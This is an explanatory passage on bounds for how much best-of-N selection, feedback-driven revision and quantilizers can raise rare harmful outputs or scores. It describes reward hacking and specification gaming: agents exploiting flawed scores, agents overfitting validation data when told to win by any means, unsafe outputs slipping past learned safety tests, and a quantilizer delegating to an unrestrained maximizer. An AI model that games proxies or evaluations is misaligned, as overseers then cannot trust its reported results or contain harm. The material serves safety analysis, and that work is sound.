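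P(A) = Σ Pr(feedback is f and output is in A) ≤ Σ R_f(A) = 2ᵇ × R(A).

The last step holds because R(A) is the average of R_f(A) over 2ᵇ equally likely strings. The proof works for any source of feedback, even an attacker who can predict everything the reviser will do. It requires only that the reviser receive no other information about the tests.

Ten pass/fail results can make an output at most 2¹⁰, or 1,024, times as likely as it is under R, so the max-divergence from R is at most 6.93 nats. The example with ten settings reaches this limit. Flipping settings at random leaves them random, so a reviser given random results produces the working program once in 1,024 runs on average, while a reviser given the real results always produces it. The KL divergence is also 6.93 nats, so the reduction of almost one nat for independent draws doesn't apply to revision.

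The earlier limit for choosing one of n samples is a special case. If the reviser writes n independent drafts and then receives one message identifying the draft to return, the message carries log₂ n bits and the factor is n. A random message picks a random draft, which is a sample from the base distribution.

Many loops stop at the first passing result, which leaves far fewer possible feedback strings. With up to ten results, the first pass can come at any of ten points or not at all, so there are 11 possible strings and the factor is 11 instead of 1,024. The baseline is then a reviser that receives one of those 11 strings at random.

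### What the bound compares

The bound compares the real reviser's output with the randomly fed reviser's output, not with the base model's first answer. The two comparisons can give very different results.

Without feedback, b is zero and the factor is 1, but rewriting can still change the output a great deal. In *Understanding Performance Gap Between Parallel and Sequential Sampling in Large Reasoning Models* (2026), models answered competition problems repeatedly without outside feedback. This worked less well than drawing independent answers, and asking the model to look for its own mistakes worked less well than asking it to answer again.

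Rewriting can also help without informative feedback. In one of Yen and colleagues' conditions, the model learned only that each attempt had failed, and the loop stopped once an attempt passed the tests. Claude Sonnet 4.6 solved 17 to 26 percentage points more coding tasks within five attempts than with five independent answers. The tests only determined when to stop, as they do for independent answers, so the gain came from Sonnet rereading its failed code.

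In a more extreme case, training can move a model far from where it began even when all the feedback is random. In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained a language model with rewards set by coin flips, on prompts that kept a math instruction but replaced the question with random tokens. The model's accuracy on real arithmetic problems started at 20.5%, and the best of 32 runs ended at 68.5%.

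A developer can at least measure R by replacing the real test results with coin flips and running the reviser many times. The factor increases the number of runs needed. After ten bits of feedback, showing with 95% confidence that some failure occurs in at most 1% of real runs takes about 307,000 runs on random feedback, all without that failure. For the loop that stops at the first pass, about 3,300 runs are enough.

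### The source in statistics

Computer scientists derived this bound for analysts who use the results of earlier tests to choose the next test on the same data, a practice called adaptive data analysis. Standard error rates assume that the analyst chose every test in advance. In *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) prove that if each possible analysis would mislead her with probability at most β when fixed in advance, and k bits can describe the earlier results, then the analysis she reaches misleads her with probability at most 2ᵏ × β. Their proof uses the same sum over feedback strings, but the randomness comes from the dataset instead of the reviser's choices.

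They also simulated what can go wrong, using data with random labels so that no classifier could truly be more than 50% accurate. Their simulated analyst checked 10,000 attributes against a holdout set, which is data reserved for the final evaluation, and built a classifier from 500 that seemed to predict the label. On the same holdout set, the classifier appeared to be over 63% accurate.

Dwork and colleagues get a smaller factor when most answers are the same. If at most B of m yes/no answers can be "yes", there are at most about mᴮ possible strings of answers instead of 2ᵐ. Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026), in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, applied this idea to AI agents that develop machine learning models. After each submission, the agent learned only whether it had beaten its previous best. With 50 submissions and seven improvements, there are about 14 million possible strings,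 compared with about 10¹⁵ for 50 unrestricted answers. *Certified Long-Horizon Code Agent Evolution via Validation-Gated Skill Optimization* (2026) uses a similar count for a code agent that changes only when it accepts an update.

On all eight datasets, the one-bit agents did at least as well on fresh data as agents that saw full numerical scores. This is probably because the agents were choosing among strategies that differed widely in performance.

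The count is valid only if the agent learns about the validation data through the bits alone. Bertran and colleagues kept the validation examples out of the agents' workspace. When they gave agents the examples and told them to maximize validation accuracy by any means, 38 of 102 checkpoints scored over 10% better on the validation data than on fresh data. The researchers acknowledge that a model could also have memorized validation examples during its original training.

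*How much does your data exploration overfit?* (Russo and Zou, 2015) replaces the count of strings with mutual information, which measures how much the analyst's choice depends on noise in the data. If that information is I nats and each estimate has a spread of σ, the reported result is off by at most σ√(2I) on average. This bound has the same form as the earlier limit on how much a given KL divergence can raise the reward. The paper also proves that the information from successive rounds adds up.

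Ten pass/fail results carry at most 6.93 nats of information. If a developer revises a system using ten such results, then reports its score on the same 1,000 test items that supplied them, the score is therefore at most about 6 percentage points too high on average. If each result was 95% likely to be a pass, it carries 0.20 nats, and the limit falls to about 3 points.

Mutual information, like KL divergence, gives a weaker guarantee for rare events. Dwork and colleagues show that ten bits of mutual information could raise an event's chance from one in a billion without feedback to about 17%. But if there are only 2¹⁰ possible feedback strings, the same event's chance stays below about one in a million.

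### Feedback in words

*VERSE* (2026), which describes a method for automatically improving the software around an AI agent, compares kinds of feedback by the number of values each can take. The table gives these counts for 100 pass/fail tasks and adds one for a written critique of 100 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000.

| Feedback in each round | Nats per round | Factor after ten rounds |
|---|---|---|
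| Whether the result improved | 0.69 | 1,024 |
| Number of tasks solved | 4.6 | 10²⁰ |
| Which tasks changed, and in which direction | up to 110 | 10⁴⁷⁷ |
| A 100-token critique | 1,082 | 10⁴⁶⁹⁹ |

Verbal feedback makes the bound vacuous. A factor of 10⁴⁶⁹⁹ rules nothing out, and it shouldn't, because a critic could simply dictate the answer.

Most critiques carry much less information than their length allows. On the domain-reasoning tasks, Yen and colleagues measured the share of requirements failed by the first attempt that the best later attempt met. Independent retries fixed 36.5% of these failures, and bare failure notices fixed 34.4%. The critic's knowledge mattered far more than whether it wrote in sentences. Critiques fixed 73.8% when the model writing them had seen the grading rubric and 36.8% when it hadn't.

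When the critic is a language model, a more useful baseline is the same process with the rubric hidden from the critic. The two processes differ only in how the critiques are written, so by the chain rule, the KL divergence between complete runs is the sum of the expected divergences between informed and uninformed critiques. By the data-processing inequality, this sum also bounds the divergence between the final outputs. A developer can estimate the bound by computing the probability of each actual critique with and without the rubric in the critic's prompt. If the rubric accounts for 0.1 nats per token, a 100-token critique adds 10 nats instead of 1,082. When the tests also decide which of K attempts to return, the bound rises by at most ln K.

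Models also fail to act on much of the feedback they receive. Yen and colleagues found that 48% of the revised programs from Qwen3 Coder Flash were identical to the previous attempt. An AI annotator judged that 22% of 842 revisions by several models addressed none of the remaining feedback.

### Selection that the log does not show

A bound based on a count is guaranteed only if the count includes every choice that depended on outputs. If a log shows a single best-of-16 run, but the developer also made such choices without recording them, a bound calculated from the log may be too low.

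| What happened | Factor | Combined factor | Max-divergence limit (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The system returned the best of 16 | 16 | 16 | 2.77 |
| The developer ran it five times and kept her favorite result | 5 | 80 | 4.38 |
| She chose the prompt from eight after seeing their outputs | 8 | 640 | 6.46 |
| A reviser rewrote each candidate using ten pass/fail results | 1,024 | 655,360 | 13.39 |

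The factors multiply because the bound sums over the options at each choice. Trying five random seeds and keeping the best result counts as five runs. Each prompt has its own base distribution, so the factor for prompts is relative to a prompt picked at random from the eight. If the developer keeps rewriting the prompt in response to what she sees, she is giving feedback in words, and the count no longer gives a useful bound.

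Tuning the scorer raises the limit when the limit depends on the scorer. A fixed filter that passes 10% of outputs makes no output more than ten times as likely as it was under the base distribution. If the developer tries four such filters on the same candidates and keeps the one whose surviving output she prefers, the limit rises to 40. With best-of-16, the limit stays at 16 however often she adjusts the scorer on the same candidates, because it holds for any scorer.

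The count also has to include options that nobody tried but would have tried if the results had been different. Russo and Zou describe an analyst, Bob, who has data on 2,000 genes and three possible measures of weight change. After looking at some plots, he picks one measure, drops half the genes, and reports the strongest of the remaining 1,000 correlations. With other data he would have picked differently, so the count has to include all 6,000 possible correlations.

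Mao and colleagues prove that picking one of N finished training runs introduces at most log₂ N bits of information about which answers are correct, or three bits for eight runs. They note that this bound excludes earlier choices of method that used correct answers. They disclose that their own settings came from an exploratory sweep over 34 configurations, and choosing one of 34 can add another 5.1 bits.

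A few bits of selection can change a reported score substantially. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) found that some companies could test several model variants privately on Chatbot Arena, a public ranking based on users' votes, and publish only the one they preferred. In its simulations, testing ten variants raised the best score by about 100 points, although choosing one of ten takes only 3.3 bits.

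When a system only selects among outputs drawn from one prompt, the total number of draws, including discarded ones, limits the combined effect of reruns, seeds and scorer changes. A provider's bill may reveal that total even if the developer deleted the outputs. The bill doesn't show what information a reviser received between drafts, so a system that revises needs a fuller log. *The More You Automate, the Less You See* (2025) required a version-controlled record of every experimental trial in its tests of AI systems that carry out research. A similar record for a reviser would have to include every message it received.

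## What the bounds guarantee about rare harmful outputs

A developer who knows how many candidates a system draws can limit how often it returns something harmful, even without specifying every kind of harm in advance. Jessica Taylor based an AI design, the quantilizer, on this idea in 2016. It ranks the outputs of a base distribution by score and samples from the top fraction f in proportion to their base probabilities. With f = 0.01, it samples from the top 1%.

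Taylor was thinking of agents that choose actions, such as a system designed to make money on the stock market regardless of whether it causes a crash. *New paper*, an announcement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where she worked, suggests using the actions a person would be likely to take as the base distribution. The quantilizer then falls between imitating a person and maximizing the score.

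A quantilizer uses rejection sampling with a score threshold that a fraction f of base outputs pass. If outputs tie at the threshold, it keeps only enough of their probability to bring the total to f. So no output becomes more than 1/f times as likely as it is under the base distribution.

### The cost guarantee

Let c(y) be the harm that output y does, in any unit, with c(y) never negative. The average harm after selection is

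Σ P(y)c(y) = Σ [P(y)/q(y)] × q(y)c(y) ≤ (1/f) × Σ q(y)c(y).

A 0.1-quantilizer therefore does at most 10 times as much harm on average as the base distribution, and a 0.01-quantilizer at most 100 times as much.

The proof uses only the cap on the density ratio, so the guarantee holds for every procedure with such a cap. The factor is n for any choice among n candidates, the average number of draws for a system that decides when to stop, and the product of the branching numbers for a tree search. For example, if bugs in a model's code cost users an average of $0.05 per answer, bugs in the answers chosen by best-of-16 cost them an average of at most $0.80 per answer, whatever the scorer rewards. If the cost c(y) is 1 for harmful outputs and 0 for all others, the guarantee limits the probability of a harmful output.

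If a procedure makes one output R times as likely, and that output causes all the harm, the average harm is multiplied by R. A developer who knows nothing about how harmful each output is must therefore limit every density ratio to 10 to guarantee that average harm stays within ten times its base value. Under that limit, a 0.1-quantilizer has the highest average score, for the same reason that rejection sampling has the highest win rate at a given max-divergence.

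Carey (2019) points out in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* that the harm has no limit if an agent can take actions that the base never takes. This also affects agents that add an imitation bonus to their score and then always take the highest-scoring action, because any single action has base probability zero when the range of actions is continuous.

### What the KL divergence alone can prove

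Suppose a base model writes something harmful once in a million attempts. Best-of-1000 can make this at most 1,000 times as likely, so it returns a harmful output at most 0.1% of the time.

Now suppose a developer knows only that a system's KL divergence from the base is 5.91 nats, the limit for best-of-1000. Let s be the system's rate of harmful outputs. By the data-processing inequality, the divergence between "harmful" and "not harmful" before and after selection is at most 5.91 nats:

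s ln(s/10⁻⁶) + (1 − s) ln[(1 − s)/(1 − 10⁻⁶)] ≤ 5.91.

The two sides are equal at s = 0.478, so the KL figure alone is compatible with harmful outputs 48% of the time. No argument from the KL figure alone could lower this number, because a system that returns harmful outputs at that rate and otherwise behaves like the base has a KL divergence of exactly 5.91 nats from it.

The table gives the highest possible rate of harmful outputs, first from the number of candidates and then from the KL divergence alone.

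| Base rate of harm | Best-of-16 | Any system at 1.84 nats | Best-of-1000 | Any system at 5.91 nats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 1.6% | 36% | 63% | 90% |
| 1 in a million | 0.0016% | 17% | 0.1% | 48% |
| 1 in a billion | 0.0000016% | 10% | 0.0001% | 32% |

When harm is rare, the limits from counting candidates shrink in proportion to its base rate, while the KL limits barely change. Raising an event's probability from a tiny ε to s takes roughly s × ln(1/ε) nats, so the KL limit depends on the base rate only through its logarithm. A divergence of 5.91 nats ensures a limit of 0.1% only if the base rate is below about 10⁻²⁵⁷⁰.

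Two systems with the same KL divergence can therefore have very different limits on how often they produce harmful outputs. If reinforcement learning moves a model 5.91 nats from its base, and the developer knows nothing else about it, the limit is 48%. A quantilizer at the same divergence keeps the top 1 in 368 outputs, so its limit is 0.037%. Chi-squared divergence is more sensitive to large density ratios than KL divergence, and it gives a limit in between. It is at most 499 for best-of-1000, and solving the same two-outcome problem with that figure gives a limit of 2.2%.

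### Safety tests that miss some harm

Suppose 1 in 10,000 of a model's outputs is harmful and a safety test misses 1% of these. Then one output in a million is harmful and passes the test. If the system redraws until an output passes, and 90% of outputs pass, the rate of harmful outputs falls to 1.1 in a million.

If the test also checks for other things, such as accuracy, and only 0.5% of outputs pass, retrying makes every passing output 200 times as likely. The rate of harm then becomes 1 in 5,000, twice what it was with no test. A test reduces the rate of harm only if harmful outputs pass less often than outputs overall. A developer can check this by comparing the test's miss rate with its overall pass rate.

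Many systems return the highest-scoring candidate among those that pass a safety test. *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling* (2026) gives an example with two possible outputs. The unsafe one has a small base probability ε, narrowly passes a learned safety test, and gets the higher reward score. The system returns it whenever it appears among the N candidates, so the probability of an unsafe output is 1 − (1 − ε)ᴺ. With ε at one in a million, that probability is 0.1% for 1,000 candidates and 95% for 3 million.

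This example reaches the counting limit exactly, so a tighter limit requires some knowledge of the scorer or the test. Knowing that the test is accurate on average isn't enough, because the test's root-mean-square error in this example is at most √ε, or 0.001, if safety scores run from 0 to 1. The paper also proves more generally that the system almost always returns an unsafe output once batches contain many unsafe passing candidates above some score and almost no safe ones.

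### Many answers over a deployment

A deployed system may give millions of answers. If it gives m answers, each selected from n candidates, and the base probability of a harmful answer is always at most ε given the conversation so far, then the expected number of harmful answers is at most m × n × ε. This holds even if the answers influence one another, because expected values always add.

If the base model's rate of harmful answers is one in a million, a million of its answers would include about one harmful answer on average, and a million best-of-16 answers would include at most 16 on average. To keep the chance of even one harmful answer among those million best-of-16 answers below 1%, the developer needs a base rate of 1 in 1.6 billion or less.

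The calculation assumes that each harmful answer causes harm on its own. MIRI notes that ordinary quantilizers do badly in repeated games, where harm can come from a combination of actions. Suppose an agent makes 30 choices between two options, the base picks each option with probability 1/2, and one particular sequence of choices causes a disaster. The base produces that sequence about once in a billion attempts. An agent that applies a 0.5-quantilizer to each choice only doubles the probability of its preferred option, from 1/2 to 1, but it produces the disaster every time if it prefers every option in that sequence.

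If the agent instead ranks complete sequences and picks randomly from the top half, the disaster happens at most about twice in a billion attempts. But the agent has to evaluate whole plans before making its first choice, and it selects much less strongly.

### How far the average score can rise

The square-root limit from the first section, σ√(2K) for a KL divergence of K nats, also caps the benefit the developer can get from selection. Mroueh proves that it holds not only for normally distributed scores but for any score r that is sub-Gaussian under the base distribution, which means that for every number λ the average of e^(λ(r − mean)) is at most e^(λ²σ²/2). Roughly, extreme scores have to be as rare as they would be under a normal distribution with standard deviation σ.

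The proof starts from the fact that, for any distribution P with divergence K,

λ × (rise in average score) − K ≤ ln(average of e^(λ(r − mean)) under the base),

with equality for the tilted distribution. For a sub-Gaussian score, the right side is at most λ²σ²/2, and choosing the best positive λ gives the limit, as in the normal case. A negative λ gives the same limit on how far the average can fall. No selection or training method can exceed it, because the proof makes no assumption about how P arose.

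For best-of-16 the limit is 1.92σ, and with normally distributed scores the actual gain is 1.77σ. Mroueh also covers scores with somewhat heavier tails, for which the limit is σ√(2K) + bK, where b measures how heavy the upper tail is. Exponentially distributed scores with mean 1 have σ = 1 and b = 1, so the limit for best-of-16 is 3.75, and the actual gain is 2.38.

These results concern the score used for selection, which is only a proxy for the true score. If the proxy is never wrong by more than e, the gain in proxy score and the gain in true score differ by at most 2e times the total variation distance between the base and selected distributions. For best-of-16, this limit is 1.56e. But e is the largest error on any output, so a single answer that the proxy overrates by 100 points makes e at least 100.

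### Heavy-tailed scores

The square-root limit fails when extreme scores are too common. A score is heavy-tailed if the chance of exceeding t falls more slowly than any exponential function of t. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that for such a score, a distribution can have an arbitrarily high average score and an arbitrarily small KL divergence from the base.

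The construction raises the probability of scores above t to c/t, for some constant c, and leaves the relative odds among outputs on the same side of t unchanged. The average score rises by at least about c. As t grows, the divergence from the base distribution shrinks to zero, because the system so rarely returns outputs that score above t.

Suppose a fraction 1/t³ of base outputs score above t for every t ≥ 1. The average base score is then 1.5. Setting c = 10 gives these results.

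| Threshold t | Base chance of exceeding t | New chance | KL divergence (nats) | New average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in a million | 10% | 1.06 | 16.3 |
| 1,000 | 1 in a billion | 1% | 0.15 | 16.5 |
| 1,000,000 | 10⁻¹⁸ | 0.001% | 0.0003 | 16.5 |

If the extreme scores are errors in the proxy, then in the last row the proxy rises elevenfold while the true value of the outputs hardly changes. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart, and a tight limit on KL divergence doesn't prevent it.

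A limit on the density ratio rules out the last row, which makes some outputs ten trillion times as likely. No realistic number of draws can do that. The cost guarantee also applies to the score when the score is never negative, so best-of-16 can raise the average score from 1.5 to at most 16 × 1.5 = 24. In this example, the average rises to about 3.4. If the harm is the amount by which the proxy overrates an output, best-of-16 also multiplies the average harm by at most 16.

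Selection may bring no benefit even when the possible harm is bounded. Kwa and colleagues study a system that, like a quantilizer, keeps only outputs whose proxy score exceeds a threshold. They treat the proxy as the true value plus an independent error. If the error is heavy-tailed and the true value has much lighter tails, raising the threshold eventually returns the average true value to its base level, because nearly every output above the threshold got there through error. Making f smaller then increases the possible harm without any benefit. If the error has light enough tails and the true value has no upper limit, raising the threshold instead increases the average true value without limit.

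It matters here that the error is independent of the true value. Suppose true values follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The proxy is exact for outputs more than one standard deviation from the average, but it adds a normal error with standard deviation 2 to the rest. These errors have light tails, yet the highest proxy scores come mostly from outputs near the average, and the average true value of outputs scoring above a threshold goes to zero as the threshold rises.

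Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in the scores of two open reward models, one based on Pythia 1.4B and the other Starling 7B. The Pythia-based model's scores on random text were roughly normal, as were Starling's on 16,000 texts written by Llama 7B-chat. Starling's scores on random text were harder to classify. The researchers also searched for texts that Starling overrates, but found no case like those in the table above. Returning the best text they found 1% of the time would move Llama 13.35 nats from its usual outputs and raise the average reward by only about 0.02. But the search covered a tiny share of possible texts, and light tails in the reward only suggest light tails in the error.

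A developer can rule out heavy tails by capping the reward, but Kwa and colleagues warn that this can introduce a new error. For example, a trading agent with capped rewards is penalized no more for a ruinous loss than for a large one.

### Harm that benefits conceal

The cost guarantee counts only harm, but the base distribution may contain actions with large hidden benefits and others with large hidden costs. Carey models this by splitting the true value of an action into the score the agent can see and a hidden part. Suppose the hidden part averages at least −k under the base and never exceeds c. Then c minus the hidden part is a non-negative cost, with a base average of at most c + k. Applying the cost guarantee to it shows that the hidden part averages at least

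−k/f − (1/f − 1)c

under a quantilizer. With f = 0.1 and k = 1, this is −10 if there are no hidden benefits, and −9,010 if they can reach 1,000. The second figure is so low because the quantilizer might keep the costly actions and drop the beneficial ones that balanced them.

Carey proves that if hidden benefits and costs both have no limit, only exact imitation of the base has any guarantee. If costs have a limit but benefits don't, either imitation or maximizing the score has a better guarantee than a quantilizer. A quantilizer makes most sense when the visible score already captures the good the agent can do and the worry is unlisted side effects. Screening for dangerous text is close to this case, but running a business isn't, because ordinary business decisions can have large hidden benefits and costs.

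### Finding a base that is safe enough

One objection is that the guarantees are useful only if the base rate of harm is known and tiny. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below one in a million, a developer has to check about 3 million base outputs and find no harm. Best-of-1000 sampling could still return a harmful output up to 0.1% of the time. Lowering that limit to one in a million requires checking about 3 billion base outputs and finding no harm.

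Testing the finished best-of-1000 system directly would also take 3 billion draws, but the developer would have to check only the 3 million outputs it returned, so direct testing takes less work for a single fixed system. The ratio bound is more useful for a developer who changes scorers often or lets customers supply their own, because one set of tests on the base model covers every scorer, including ones that don't exist yet. The bound is also more practical at small n. After 3 million harmless base outputs, the limit on the harmful output rate of any best-of-4 system is four in a million.

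In either case, the test prompts have to resemble those that users will send. The bounds apply to each prompt separately, and an attacker can look for prompts with a much higher base rate. MIRI acknowledges that a quantilizer depends heavily on how its designers specify the base distribution. A model that imitates people also imitates careless and malicious ones, so human-like behavior isn't automatically a safe base.

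### Tasks that need strong selection

Selection has to be strong when the base model rarely succeeds. Let g be the base probability of success. A procedure that makes no output more than R times as likely succeeds at most R × g of the time, so succeeding half the time requires R of at least 0.5/g. If harm has base probability ε, then with the smallest such R the bound on harm is 0.5 × ε/g, which depends on how rare harm is relative to success.

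| Base rate of success | Base rate of harm | R needed to succeed half the time | Limit on harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 1 in a billion | 50 | 1 in 20 million |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 in a billion | 5,000 | 1 in 200,000 |
| 1 in a million | 1 in a million | 500,000 | 50% |

These bounds are reassuring for tasks the base model already solves occasionally. For a task far beyond the base model, such as a research problem it would solve once in a trillion attempts, the bound on the probability of harm would be too loose to help unless the base model's harmful outputs were far rarer still.

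Carey tested quantilizers on three simple control tasks with flawed scores. Agents that maximized the scores exploited the flaws. A simulated car stayed on a hill instead of driving to the finish, a one-legged robot leaned forward until it fell, and a pinball player trapped the ball between two bumpers. Carey's quantilizers, which learned by imitating only the highest-scoring fraction of recorded human play, did better than the maximizers on the true goal in all three tasks.

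Quantilizers compared less favorably with plain imitation. A quantilizer with f = 0.01 did substantially better than imitation on the robot task, but quantilizers did somewhat worse on the other two, including pinball, the only task where the theoretical guarantee applied. Carey notes that the agents had limited recordings and learned only an approximation of the top fraction.

Stronger selection also requires more samples. A quantilizer with f = 0.01 needs about 100 draws per answer, which is practical, but one with f at one in a million needs about a million. Training a model to produce such answers in one draw would avoid the extra sampling, but an imperfectly trained model no longer has a cap on its density ratio. According to a comment on Forethought's newsletter, how to train a quantilizer is an open problem. Developers who want the guarantee today have to draw all the samples, which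 in practice keeps selection mild.

### An optimizer with a few bits

Some critics argue that a quantilizer is only an optimizer with a short output. Suppose both systems have the same long list of random draws from the base distribution. About one in every 1/f draws belongs to the top fraction f, so an optimizer can identify one of these draws in roughly log₂(1/f) bits, or about 10 bits when f = 1/1000. Conversely, suppose the base distribution is over computer programs and gives each program of b bits a probability of about 2⁻ᵇ. A quantilizer with f near 2⁻ᵇ then does about as well as an optimizer that can write any program of b bits. Because a short program can be dangerous, the critics conclude that a quantilizer can be too.

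The second half of this argument depends on the base. Under random programs, a dangerous 20-bit program appears about once in a million draws, and selection that can multiply an output's probability by a million can make it the usual output. If the base is a record of ordinary human work, in which equally dangerous plans appear once in a trillion draws, the same selection produces one at most once in a million attempts. The objection is therefore a good reason to reject a base in which dangerous plans are common.

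The same reasoning applies to delegation. An agent that only has to reach a good enough score could do so by building a second agent that maximizes the score without restraint. MIRI argues that a quantilizer can avoid this if such delegation is very unlikely under its base distribution. A 0.01-quantilizer is at most 100 times as likely to build a maximizer as the base distribution implies. If the people it imitates build one in every billion decisions, the quantilizer does so in at most one in 10 million. But if they hand 1% of their work to powerful optimizers, the quantilizer could hand over all of its work.
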